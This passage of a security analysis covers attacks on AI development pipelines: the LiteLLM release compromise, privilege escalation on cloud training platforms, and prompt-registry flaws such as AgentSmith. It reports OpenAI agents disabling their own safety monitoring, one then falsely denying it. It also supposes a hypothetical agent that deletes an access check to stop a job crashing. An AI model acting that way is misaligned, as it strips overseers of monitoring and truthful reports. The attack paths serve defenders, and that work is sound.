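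On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository that contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system through which AI agents could file pull requests. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). Under the payment card industry's standard, this exposure would have been reason enough to change the key.

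On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents only needed permission to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had the owner's permissions on every repository. The attacker used it to run workflows that copied out the secrets available to LiteLLM's runners, including the tokens of two engineers who maintained the code.

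On 21 October the attacker set out to make the release pipeline fetch its package from a malicious repository. The change needed approvals the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the approval requirement.

Normally, an authorised engineer had to start each LiteLLM release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule so it could release more often, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it, so the record showed two people agreeing. Wang concedes that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token, but he believes they used the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log.

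This weakens a common check on packages, whether a release came from the project's usual pipeline. The check would have flagged LiteLLM's March versions and the last two from Ultralytics, because the attackers uploaded those directly. It would have passed Ultralytics 8.3.41 and LiteLLM 1.107.0, which the real pipelines published. A fuller provenance record would also have named the source repository, where an attentive reader could have spotted "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI". Similarly, a record that the furniture shop's own fine-tuning job produced an adapter gives little assurance if an attacker controlled the runner that started the job.

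### How people noticed

None of the three attacks came to light because a victim was watching its own logs.

| Malicious release | First signs | Upload to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | Users saw that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and that processors ran at 100% | About 12 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | A machine ran out of memory | 2 hours 32 minutes |
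| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | An outside security researcher reported it | 1 hour 44 minutes |

In March, a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine's memory was full, according to Snyk. A user named McMahon investigated and published his findings, and PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Without this mistake, the package might have stayed up much longer.

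LiteLLM says the malicious March versions were online for about 40 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with PyPI's figures. PyPI reports about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute across all versions, or some 68,000 in 40 minutes, well below the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. PyPI's longer figure is more plausible, and the difference matters to anyone checking whether they installed a malicious version.

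Pipeline logs were more useful for that purpose. Runners usually record which packages they install, and LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search those logs for the two version numbers. If a log has expired or access is denied, the GitHub script counts the job as having no match, so a clean result may only mean that the script couldn't read the log. Even when a log lists a bad version, it doesn't show which secrets the malware found.

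The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline of the October attack. On 10 October the attacker deleted the records of the two secret-stealing runs within minutes. On 21 October the attacker also deleted the records of the release, about 15 minutes after the package appeared. LiteLLM could still reconstruct the sequence almost to the minute, so other records must have survived. Run records that an administrator can delete don't qualify as an audit log, even if they are detailed.

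LiteLLM could have noticed the attack sooner. The attacker held the owner's access for eleven days before the release. On the day of the release, the attacker overrode the repository's protections between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, then published the package at 11:39. It was the middle of the night in California, but an alert that woke someone whenever protections were overridden might have stopped the release. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, and LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00.

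### What the thieves did with the keys

Most known misuse is theft of computing power. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. This has cost victims hundreds of thousands in cloud bills, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

Within about four and a half hours of LiteLLM's October release being uploaded, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. The security company Wiz reported this and counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. Wang wrote that the attacker had mainly looked for more keys to AI models inside LiteLLM's own systems.

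At least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October 2026. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), by researchers at Wiz, traces a stolen key to one of them. Within 30 minutes of the breach, somebody made a single test call with the key. For the next few days a small program used it occasionally, apparently to check that it still worked. On the fourth day the thief tried models from several companies, then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, roughly 90% of which succeeded.

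The victim could have limited this in two ways. It could have caught the call from a home internet address, an obvious anomaly for a key previously used heavily from the platform's own servers. It could also have restricted the key to the region it needed, which would have made the key much less useful to the thief. The key's policy allowed calls through data centres all over the world, so the thief could spread the load and avoid most of Amazon's usage limits.

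The published accounts of these attacks neither report nor rule out that someone used stolen keys to start a fine-tuning job, read a prompt registry or copy a vector database. Running 800,000 model calls produces a bill and a spike in traffic, but reading every prompt in a registry costs almost nothing and may look like a normal fetch by the application. It leaves no trace if the platform doesn't record data events. A thief who wants to sell access also has less reason to hide than one who wants to alter an adapter, so the known cases are probably skewed towards attacks that are easy to notice.

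These incidents strongly support the part of the argument for equal treatment that concerns broad credentials, because they show that attackers look for such credentials and use them to reach other systems. They also show that an attacker with a stolen runner credential would have had the opportunity to read or change prompts, adapters and embeddings, but not that any attacker did.

### When the pipeline's user is an AI agent

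Much of the code that enters these pipelines no longer comes from people. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Anthropic's share is probably higher than most companies' because it builds such models, but LiteLLM, a far smaller company, also had agents proposing changes.

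LiteLLM's platform gave the agents the owner's personal token instead of their own service account. GitHub would normally record the agents' actions under the owner's name, so an investigator reviewing the history would find the actions of the owner, the agents and an attacker with the token under a single identity.

Giving each agent a separate account solves only part of the problem, because an agent may read more into its instructions than the person who gave them meant. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Because an agent's report of its own work can be false, it can't replace a log that the agent is unable to edit.

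Suppose a support manager at the furniture shop asks an agent to stop the nightly embedding job from crashing. The agent finds that the job crashes while checking who may read each wiki page, so it deletes the check. The next morning, every employee can search the page on supplier disputes. If the agent used the manager's login, the log attributes the change to her, though she never saw it. If it used an account shared by all the shop's agents, the log doesn't identify anyone who can explain the change.

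To resolve this, an investigator needs the log to record the agent, the particular run, the person who delegated the task and whoever approved the change. The log should also include the wording of the request, since the dispute will be about what the request allowed. The approval should identify the exact version the approver saw, because an agent can keep editing afterwards. In the shop's case, the log would then show that the manager had asked for a repair and that nobody had agreed to remove the access check.

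The card standard's six fields record one user per entry and no approver, so a company could fill in every field correctly and still not know who wanted the change.

The names in a log can also be wrong if someone else used those people's credentials. The log for LiteLLM's October release named one engineer as starting it and another as approving it, but neither had done so. Requiring the device in the office for approval would have made the approval harder to fake, although someone with the owner's token could have changed that rule. LiteLLM had dropped the requirement to release faster. Companies whose agents produce more changes than their staff can review will feel the same pressure.

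## Security tests of model training platforms

In October 2026, an attacker used tokens stolen from two LiteLLM engineers to publish a malicious version of the software. Training platforms attach an identity to every job, so someone can sometimes act under a more powerful identity than their own without stealing anything. Since 2024, security researchers have shown this on the platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell cloud security products, and most tested accounts they had set up themselves. The cloud providers disputed the severity of some findings but changed software, default permissions or documentation in response to most.

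### How starting a job gives access to an identity

A fine-tuning job has to read training data and store an adapter, so it needs its own permissions. The developer who starts the furniture shop's monthly job may have no access to the ticket archive, but the job does. For example, a training job on SageMaker, Amazon's training platform, reads its input with the execution role named in the request, according to AWS. An execution role is AWS's equivalent of the job's service account.

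Running a training job with more access than the developer has is fairly safe if the developer can only choose a dataset and a few settings, since the provider's own code does the training. But many platforms also accept custom jobs, in which the developer supplies the program. That program can obtain the job's temporary credentials, because legitimate training code needs them to fetch its data. A developer who can't open the ticket archive could therefore write a job that copies it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a trusted program uses its broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

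Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and deploying models, and published the results as *ModeLeak* in November 2024. The researchers needed only permission to create custom jobs. They submitted a job containing their own code, and Google ran it under a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages for the customer.

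That service agent could create, read, change and delete every storage bucket (a named container for files) in the customer's project, the unit in which Google groups a customer's resources. It could also access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. If a company kept customer records in BigQuery, anyone with permission to start a job could therefore access a production database without handling a database password. This directly supports treating the two kinds of access alike, at least on a platform with such broad defaults.

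Google fixed the flaw, but the service agent stayed powerful. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026) described reaching the same agent through Ray, an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work over many machines. When a customer ran a Ray cluster on Vertex AI, Google attached the agent to the cluster's main machine. Anyone with the Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only, could open a command line on that machine with full administrator rights. The credentials available there allowed reading and writing in storage buckets and BigQuery, but not changing accounts or permissions.

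Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended", although it passed their report to its product team. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, found that the default identity of Vertex AI's service for hosting AI agents could read every bucket in a project. In response, Google rewrote its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account. Customers who do this can limit the permissions to what the agent needs, which also limits the damage from undiscovered attack routes.

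Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* found a similar problem in AWS, where SageMaker's quick setup created an execution role that could read and write every bucket in S3, AWS's file storage. Other AWS services keep their scripts and templates in S3, so the role could change those too. In Aqua Security's test, SageMaker loaded a malicious model from Hugging Face, and code packaged with the model altered the storage of Glue, AWS's data-processing service, throughout the account. The next Glue job to run an altered script would have given its credentials to the attacker.

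AWS narrowed the permissions of SageMaker's default role and emailed affected customers. The narrower permissions apply only to newly created roles, according to SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI*. A company that set up SageMaker before the change keeps the broad permissions until someone edits the role.

AWS also guards against the confused deputy problem by requiring anyone who starts a SageMaker job to have a separate permission, PassRole, to give the job a role. But Plerion's *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* explains that AWS checks this permission only when someone sets the role. Someone who can later change what the job or notebook does can use the role without another check.

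### Changing what an existing job runs

In Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, an attacker could run code without permission to start a job. The service keeps the scripts for each pipeline step in a storage account, Azure's equivalent of a group of buckets. In research published in July 2025, Orca Security created a user whose only permissions were to read and write that storage account. The user replaced one of the scripts, and the next scheduled job ran the replacement.

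The replacement's access depended on the identity of the machine that ran it. In Orca Security's worst case, the low-privileged user became an Owner of the Azure subscription, with control over everything in it, because single sign-on let code on the machine act as the person who had created the machine. Single sign-on was on by default, and in the test that person was an Owner. The damage would be smaller if the machine's creator had fewer permissions.

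Microsoft called the behaviour intended because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. That rule is consistent, but an administrator who gives an intern write access to some files may not realise that the intern can now run code. Microsoft has since documented the rule. It also changed the service so that scheduled jobs use a snapshot of the code that later edits in storage don't affect, and said it would turn off single sign-on by default in a future version.

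Notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, had the same weakness. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* showed that anyone with write access to the storage account could add code to a colleague's notebook and wait for the colleague or a schedule to run it. The platform's Reader role was enough until Microsoft fixed the exposure of the storage account's key to that role. Orca Security describes the snapshots as covering pipeline components and doesn't mention notebooks, so write access to storage may still be enough to change a notebook.

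SageMaker's software detects replaced files by computing a check value from each file and a secret key. An altered file fails the check unless the attacker also has the key. But the software included the key in plain text in its description of a training job, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database. Anyone who could view the description and write to the job's output storage could plant files that the next run would execute.

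AWS fixed this, then disclosed almost the same mistake in September. In *CVE-2026-83551* (2026), the key appeared in a pipeline's description, and someone who could read it and overwrite the stored files could run code in another user's pipeline. AWS also disclosed that a SageMaker component for serving models loaded them without any check.

A company that reviews access by role name would miss most of this. "Viewer" on Google's platform and "Reader" on Microsoft's each let a user run code at some point, and on AWS, permission to view a description did too when combined with write access to storage. The furniture shop's list of people who can start a fine-tuning job would be incomplete without everyone who can change the job's code or the files it loads.

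### Copying other teams' adapters

The second attack path in Unit 42's ModeLeak led to fine-tuned models. In the scenario, a data scientist downloads a model from a public library and deploys it on Vertex AI without knowing that somebody has tampered with it. The researchers tested this by deploying an altered model in their own test project. Code inside the model gave them control of the machine that served it, under a service account that Google uses for predictions.

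This account had read-only access, and the researchers' attempts to create, change and delete things all failed. But they could download the software images of all the models deployed in the project, including those deployed by other teams. They also found buckets containing the trained models, including adapters for fine-tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for such models on its website, but the underlying permissions still allowed customers to download the adapters.

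Unit 42 called the adapters highly sensitive and warned that they could reveal information from the training data. It did not try to extract any, so the test showed that someone could steal the files but not what they could learn from them. An adapter works only with its base model. If that model is available only through Google, a thief would have little immediate use for the adapter. If the furniture shop had fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, the thief could run a copy of its assistant the same day.

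Google fixed this path too, but less than two years later Unit 42 carried out the same kind of theft in another test, using the same kind of service account.

### An upload to a stranger's bucket

That test began with a flaw in how developers upload models to Vertex AI. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) showed that an attacker with no access to a company's project could replace a model while the company was uploading it.

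Developers usually upload models with a Python library from Google. The library first copies the model's files to a staging bucket, and Google's service agent then collects them. If the developer didn't name a bucket, the library built a name from the project's ID and region. Anyone who knew both could work out the name, and project IDs are often public.

Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker could create the bucket first in their own project and set its permissions to let strangers use it. When the victim uploaded a model, the library checked that a bucket with the right name existed but not who owned it, so it copied the model to the attacker's bucket.

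The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to substitute another file before Google's service agent read it. In Hadad's test, an automated function finished the swap in about 1.4 seconds, and the victim saw a normal upload. The model was saved as a Python pickle file, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens it, so the attacker's code ran as soon as the victim deployed the model.

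The attack worked only if the victim left out the bucket name and the default bucket did not yet exist in that region. This exposed companies starting their first project in a new region, but not those that already had a default bucket there.

Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity. On 31 March Google added a random value to the bucket name, making it impractical to guess. On 15 April it added the missing ownership check, so guessing the name would no longer help an attacker. Both fixes are in the library, so customers have to install them. Version pinning protected some LiteLLM users in March, but a runner pinned to an affected version of Google's library would have remained vulnerable to this flaw.

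It was the second of its kind in a few months. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) records predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, a flaw Google had patched by February. Hadad searched the library's code for such patterns with a language model, a tool attackers also have, and wrote that analysis is now much faster than when it took days.

Once the substituted model was running, Hadad obtained the credentials of the prediction account from ModeLeak's second path. In the test environment, the account could read the files of other deployed models, including a complete trained model, and list the names of all the BigQuery tables in the victim's project. Any changes Google made after ModeLeak had therefore not permanently prevented one deployed model from accessing the files of others.

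### Attacks that need only a valid login

IBM's X-Force Red team tested Azure Machine Learning, Vertex AI and a smaller platform called BigML, as Hawkins and Thompson described in January 2025 in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*. The team assumed that an attacker already had a data scientist's credentials, and its tests did not rely on any flaw.

Across these platforms, IBM demonstrated data poisoning, data extraction (downloading the training data) and model extraction (downloading a trained model).

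The platforms did what the credentials allowed, so the providers had nothing to patch. In one scenario, the attacker found a BigML key in a public code repository. BigML's keys never expire, so a key forgotten years ago could still give access to its owner's training data. IBM showed that an intruder could change a dataset, but measuring how much that would change the resulting model requires controlled experiments.

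Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, a follow-up later in 2025, covered SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking and storing models. It listed the permissions that some of the attacks required. Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 was enough to copy a model. To replace the model with one that ran his code, Hawkins needed write access to S3 but only read access to SageMaker. In another scenario, a stolen token for the source code repository was enough, because the training environment automatically fetched and ran new code.

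Hawkins wrote that he and his colleagues carried out these attacks in authorised tests for clients. This makes IBM's evidence more realistic than evidence from tests in a laboratory account, though he doesn't say how many clients there were or how often the attacks failed.

His advice comes close to the claim of equal treatment. He says companies should secure the access of people who work with training systems as they would a database administrator's, with separate accounts for administration and extra monitoring. But in a pipeline the runner starts most jobs, and measures meant for people, such as password managers and security training, don't apply to it.

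In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson also found "a lack of public detection rules" for misuse of these platforms. A detection rule is a search that a company runs over its logs to raise an alert. The gap has since narrowed. IBM's white paper included rules for all three platforms, and Hawkins later added searches for Azure Machine Learning and SageMaker. Elastic, which sells log-monitoring software and publishes its rules, released *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025) a month after IBM reported the lack of rules. It also has a rule for models imported into Amazon's Bedrock service, *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered*.

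Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* (July 2026) is the closest match to the job-identity problem. It raises an alert when a person or program creates a SageMaker job or notebook with an execution role that person or program has not used in the past seven days. Elastic warns that new team members and new pipelines will also trigger it, and labels its noise level "unknown".

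If the furniture shop used SageMaker, this rule would raise an alert for every legitimate fine-tuning run, because the job runs only once a month and would look new each time. Elastic suggests excluding known automation, which here would mean the runner's role, but an attacker who took over the runner could then start jobs without triggering the rule. Each company has to adjust the rule to its own schedule, and someone has to read the alerts.

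### Whose log would hold the evidence

None of these researchers reported that an attacker had used the paths they found. For the flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, GCVE reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". The tests showed that a path existed under particular settings but did not measure how often anyone used it. The lack of known victims is reassuring only to the extent that a victim could have noticed an attack.

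| Path | Entries that would expose it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Custom job on Vertex AI | Creation of the job, then the service agent's reads of buckets and tables | Customer, if it logs reads |
| Theft of neighbouring adapters on Vertex AI | Deployment of the altered model, then reads of the stored adapters | Customer for the deployment, Google for the reads |
| Hijacked model upload | Arrival and replacement of the file in the staging bucket | The attacker's own project |
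| Overly broad SageMaker role | Creation of the job or notebook, then the role's reads and writes in S3 | Customer, if it logs data events |
| Replaced script in Azure Machine Learning | The write to the storage account | Customer, if it has turned on storage logs |
| Stolen login | One identity listing, viewing and downloading models within a short time | Customer, if it logs data events |

Customers can't turn off Google's log of administrative changes, which probably includes the creation of a custom job. But a customer's project contains only the logs for its own resources, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* (Agent Platform is Google's current name for Vertex AI). Google runs deployed models in separate projects that it owns. Unit 42 copied the adapters from one of them, so the customer's log would have shown a colleague deploying a model but not the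 theft.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency in Vertex AI* describes logs that show customers what Google staff do with their content. Because the logs cover actions by staff, they would be unlikely to include what an attacker's code does inside a deployed model.

The victim's best clue to the hijacked upload would have been that the model uploaded successfully but its staging bucket did not appear in the company's own project. Few people would check for that unless they already suspected something.

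Customers are better placed on AWS, where they own both the execution role and the buckets. Hawkins's search for a replaced SageMaker model checks whether a single identity listed the models, viewed one, downloaded its files and uploaded new ones within 24 hours. The downloads and uploads are data events, so the search finds nothing if the company logs only management events. Azure is similar. NetSPI recommends watching Azure's Activity Log for requests to list a storage account's keys, and using the storage account's diagnostic settings to monitor changes to notebooks.

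As with the injection attack on McKinsey's Lilli, even a complete log may point to the wrong culprit. In ModeLeak's first path, the bucket reads would be logged under Google's service agent, which also reads buckets for legitimate jobs. An investigator would have to match those reads to the job running at the time and then find out who created it.

If someone copied a company's adapters before Google's 2024 fix, the company could have learned of it only from Google. Unit 42 did not report whether Google had searched its logs for earlier thefts.

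## Security tests of prompt registries

A person with only a web browser can use a prompt registry to change an assistant in about a minute, whereas a fine-tuning job takes time to run and leaves behind a new adapter. Most of the evidence on access to registries comes from vendors' documentation, which describes what each product allows but not how customers set it up. Outside researchers have also found flaws in one registry, LangSmith, owned by the software company LangChain.

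### How a new prompt reaches customers

Suppose the furniture shop keeps its prompts in Langfuse, a platform for managing and monitoring applications built on language models. Version 7 of the returns prompt is live when a support manager corrects a sentence about mattresses and saves the prompt. Every save creates a new version that nobody can edit afterwards, according to Langfuse's *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts*. This save creates version 8, but customers still get version 7 because the application fetches whichever version has the production label.

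To release her correction, the manager moves the label to version 8. The application's servers keep a copy of the prompt for 60 seconds by default, so they don't contact the registry for every customer. The first request after that minute still gets the old copy while the server fetches the new one in the background. Later requests get version 8. If the new wording causes problems, she moves the label back to version 7, and the servers switch back after about the same delay.

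The shop's code repository contains only the prompt's name and an instruction to fetch it. Neither changes when the label moves, so there is no commit for a reviewer to read or to trigger the pipeline's tests. Langfuse presents this as a benefit, and it is one for a manager who would otherwise wait for an engineer to fix a sentence. Langfuse can also copy each version to a Git repository, but the live application still takes its prompt from Langfuse, so rejecting the copy would not stop the release.

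The application could instead request version 7 by number, as Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control* describes. Each release would then need a code change, so the manager would again have to wait for an engineer.

Moving a label can also release more than new wording. In Langfuse, each prompt version can include the model's name, its settings and the definitions of the tools it may call. Several prompts can share a paragraph, such as a legal notice, by referring to that paragraph's own production label. Anyone who moves that label changes all of those prompts at once without giving any of them a new version number.

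The registry makes some parts of an investigation easier. If the shop's developers link each answer to the prompt version that produced it, as Langfuse recommends, the shop can list the customers who received answers produced by a bad prompt. Langfuse's normal functions also don't let anyone overwrite a prompt's old text, which was possible in McKinsey's Lilli.

When the servers can't reach Langfuse, they keep using their last copy of the prompt. This keeps the assistant working during an outage, but it would also keep an attacker's prompt in use, so switching off the registry would be a poor way to stop a bad prompt. The shop would have to move the label back or restart the servers with a safe prompt written into the code.

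### Who can move the production label

In Langfuse, anyone with the Member role can write prompts and, by default, move the production label. If an administrator protects the label, only administrators and owners can move it. Pakzad (2025) announced this feature in April 2025 in *Protected prompt labels*. As of September 2026, it required the Pro plan with the teams add-on, the Enterprise plan, or the self-hosted enterprise edition.

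Those roles apply to people, but programs log in with API keys, which Langfuse does not tie to any user. By default, a new project key can read and write everything in the project, and a program can move a label with a single call. The shop's application only needs to read the assistant's instructions, but if it holds a default key, an attacker who copies that key from the server can rewrite them.

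Langfuse offers a narrower key on every plan, called "Application", that can fetch prompts and send conversation records. Older keys keep their full access, and nobody can change a key's permissions after creating it, so the shop would have to issue a new key and delete the old one. Langfuse describes label protection in terms of user roles and doesn't mention API keys, so a company that relies on it should test whether a full-access key can get around it.

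LangSmith users release a saved prompt version, called a commit, by promoting it to the Production environment. By default, anyone in the workspace with permission to tag prompts can do this, according to LangChain's *Manage prompts*. On the two cheaper plans, Developer and Plus, every workspace member is an administrator, so by default every member can release a prompt. Roles with fewer permissions require the Enterprise plan.

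LangSmith's "Owners only" setting restricts promotion to the prompt's listed owners. LangSmith automatically adds the prompt's creator to that list, so the person who wrote the prompt can also release it unless another owner removes them.

MLflow's *Manage Prompt Lifecycles* calls a movable label an "alias", but the mechanism is the same. MLflow is open source and its access controls are free. Each resource has four permission levels, and a role can let users edit all prompts without letting them delete any. According to MLflow's guide to roles, these controls work only if the operator starts the server with logins turned on. The guide also prints the default administrator password, so the operator should change it. In the simplest setup, every logged-in user can read every prompt, because MLflow grants read access by default and has no rule for denying it to particular people.

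Databricks, a data platform company, runs a managed version of MLflow's registry. Databricks' *Use prompts in deployed applications* lists three permissions a user needs "to view or create prompts", including permission to manage the part of the catalogue that holds them. Taken literally, this means a company can't let someone read a prompt without also letting them change it. The feature is still in beta, so Databricks may yet separate read access from write access.

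| | Langfuse | LangSmith | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can release a prompt by default | Members, administrators, owners and full-access API keys | Anyone with the tagging permission; on cheaper plans, every workspace member | Anyone who can reach the server, until the operator turns on logins |
| How to restrict this | Protect the label | Switch the prompt to "Owners only" | Turn on logins and grant editing rights by role |
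| Plan needed for the restriction | Pro with Teams add-on, or Enterprise | None stated for "Owners only"; Enterprise for lesser roles | None |
| Plan needed for an audit log | Enterprise | Enterprise | No audit log described in the guide to roles |
| Record of who read a prompt | No | Not among the logged operations | None described |

The table has no row for a second approval because the documentation for these registries doesn't describe any setting that stops authors from releasing their own prompts. Langfuse's protected labels come closest, since a member needs an administrator to release a prompt, but an administrator can write and release one alone. According to Agenta's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, that registry has separate roles for editing and deploying, but its Developer role can do both. After the second edit to Grok's prompt, xAI promised a review that employees could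 not bypass. A company that wanted such a review with one of these products would have to build part of it.

### What the registries record

When someone moves a label, Langfuse's audit log records the time, the user or API key, and the complete state before and after, which is most of what an investigator would need. Langfuse's *Audit Logs* lists the feature as unavailable on the Hobby, Core and Pro plans, so a company can pay to protect its production label and still have no audit log of who moved it.

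Langfuse's list of log entries includes one for protecting a label but none for removing the protection, which an administrator can do in the project settings. In October 2026 the attacker who released a malicious version of LiteLLM first turned off the rule that required approval. An attacker with an administrator's account could do the same in Langfuse, and if that list is complete, the log would show that the label was moved but not that its protection was removed.

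Langfuse can also log reads, although this is off by default and again requires an Enterprise licence. The log records who opened stored conversations between customers and the assistant, and Langfuse returns the data only after writing the log entry. This is stricter than many databases, but it does not cover reads of prompts. Logging access to customer conversations more strictly than access to prompts is the right priority if the prompts hold nothing confidential.

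LangChain's *Audit logs* describes a similar arrangement for LangSmith. The log is an Enterprise feature that mainly records changes and keeps entries for up to 400 days, slightly longer than the twelve months the card industry requires. The listed operations include new prompt commits and changes to environments, which probably cover promotions. Reading a prompt is not listed. Databricks' *Prompt Registry reference* says that the company's catalogue provides audit trails for the managed version of MLflow, but does not specify which actions they cover.

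A company on a cheaper plan can assemble a partial record from notifications. Langfuse can send a message to another system whenever a label moves, and the shop could store these messages where nobody in the support team can edit them. However, the fields Langfuse lists for the message include the prompt's name, version and labels, but not the person who moved the label. LangSmith's message includes the author of a new commit, but someone who commits through the API can suppress the message. With either product, the shop could often tell when its prompt changed but might have trouble proving who changed it.

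### AgentSmith

In June 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in LangSmith that it called AgentSmith. The flaw involved the Prompt Hub, a public library where LangSmith users share prompts and agents. Noma Security rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

LangSmith lets users test a prompt on any model service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A shared prompt could include the address of that service, so an attacker could publish a useful-looking prompt that pointed to their own server. The Hacker News reported that when another user clicked "Try It", LangSmith sent the user's text and attachments to that server, and could also send the user's OpenAI key. If the server passed the request on to a real model and returned the answer, the user would see nothing odd.

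With the key, the attacker could run models at the victim's expense or look through files the victim had stored with OpenAI. The server could also alter the model's answers on their way back, according to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*.

Noma Security reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. LangSmith now warns users who try to copy a prompt that has a custom proxy setting, and shows a banner on the prompt's page. Neither company found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

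LangChain replied that the flaw was "limited to a specific feature (Prompt Hub public sharing)" and had not affected private agents or enterprise deployments. According to the statement quoted in BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith"*, it affected only people who chose to use a malicious public prompt, a small share of users. This is a fair account of how an attack would begin, and a company that wrote all its own prompts was not exposed to this flaw.

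The reply is less convincing about how far an attack could reach. A user could copy a shared prompt, along with its hostile setting, into a company's private workspace. Staff who used the copy would then send their work to the attacker through what looked like an internal prompt. LangChain acknowledged this route in its fix, which shows the warning when a user makes a copy.

AgentSmith is therefore more like the attacks on software packages than the edits to Grok. An attacker did not need access to the victim's registry, because the victim fetched the harmful prompt from a public source and trusted it. Reading the prompt's text would not have revealed the harm, which was in a setting alongside it.

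### A prompt that builds program objects

A later flaw in LangSmith, CVE-2026-45134, was in the client library that applications use to fetch their prompts. The library did not distinguish a stranger's public prompt from one from the application's own organisation, according to *CVE-2026-45134 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

LangSmith stores a prompt as a manifest, a file that can describe program objects as well as text. One such object is a connection to a model, including its address and other settings. When an application fetched the prompt, the library built the objects with whatever settings the file specified. This process, called deserialization, is risky whenever someone else can write the file. The pickle files in the attack on Google's model uploads were dangerous for a similar reason, but they could run arbitrary code, whereas LangSmith's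 library restricted which kinds of object a manifest could create.

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), the advisory for the Python version of the library, a manifest could send the application's requests to an attacker's server, along with the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the credentials for the model service. If the developer had turned on a particular option, the manifest could also read the environment variables in which many applications keep their secrets. Applications faced the most risk if they also loaded the model's configuration from the registry, which is not the default.

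The advisory gives a severity of 7.1 out of 10 to an attack in which someone publishes a harmful prompt and waits for another person to fetch it. By 2 June 2026, CISA had recorded no exploitation and had rated the technical impact as partial, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-45134*. LangChain changed the library so that it blocks public prompts unless the developer sets an option whose name begins with "dangerously".

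The advisory states that the fix does not apply to prompts from the company's own organisation. Someone with a leaked organisation key or a colleague's account can still save a malicious prompt, and the application will fetch it and build its objects without a warning. The library can't distinguish a legitimate change from a malicious one if both use a valid key. LangChain considers this risk the customer's responsibility.

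If the furniture shop used LangSmith and loaded the model's settings from it, an attacker with the shop's key could change the model's address without changing the wording of the returns prompt. A customer who asked about a broken wardrobe would still get a sensible answer, but the attacker would receive her question, the passages the assistant had retrieved from resolved tickets, and any key attached to the request. A manager who compared only the wording of the old and new versions would see no difference.

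An attacker could get that access with the runner's registry key, if the key can write prompts, or by taking over a user's account. The thieves who compromised LiteLLM were collecting keys from runners. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* describes another flaw in LangSmith that let an attacker take over the account of a logged-in user who clicked a malicious link. LangChain fixed it on its cloud service two weeks after Miggo Security reported it, and released a patch for customers' own servers five days later. The attacker could have reached system prompts and possibly customer records, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hack the AI Brain*.

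Other registries also store settings with their prompts, but what an attacker can do with them depends on the application. In Langfuse's published example, the application takes only the model's name and one other setting from the registry and builds the connection itself. An attacker who edited that prompt could switch the assistant to a worse or more expensive model, but couldn't redirect its traffic unless the application also took the server address from the registry.

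All of these flaws were in LangSmith. It may be less secure than other registries, but researchers tend to examine products that large companies use, and LangSmith's customers include Microsoft and DHL. The lack of similar reports about Langfuse or MLflow's registry is weak evidence that they are safer.

### Keeping a prompt secret and keeping it intact

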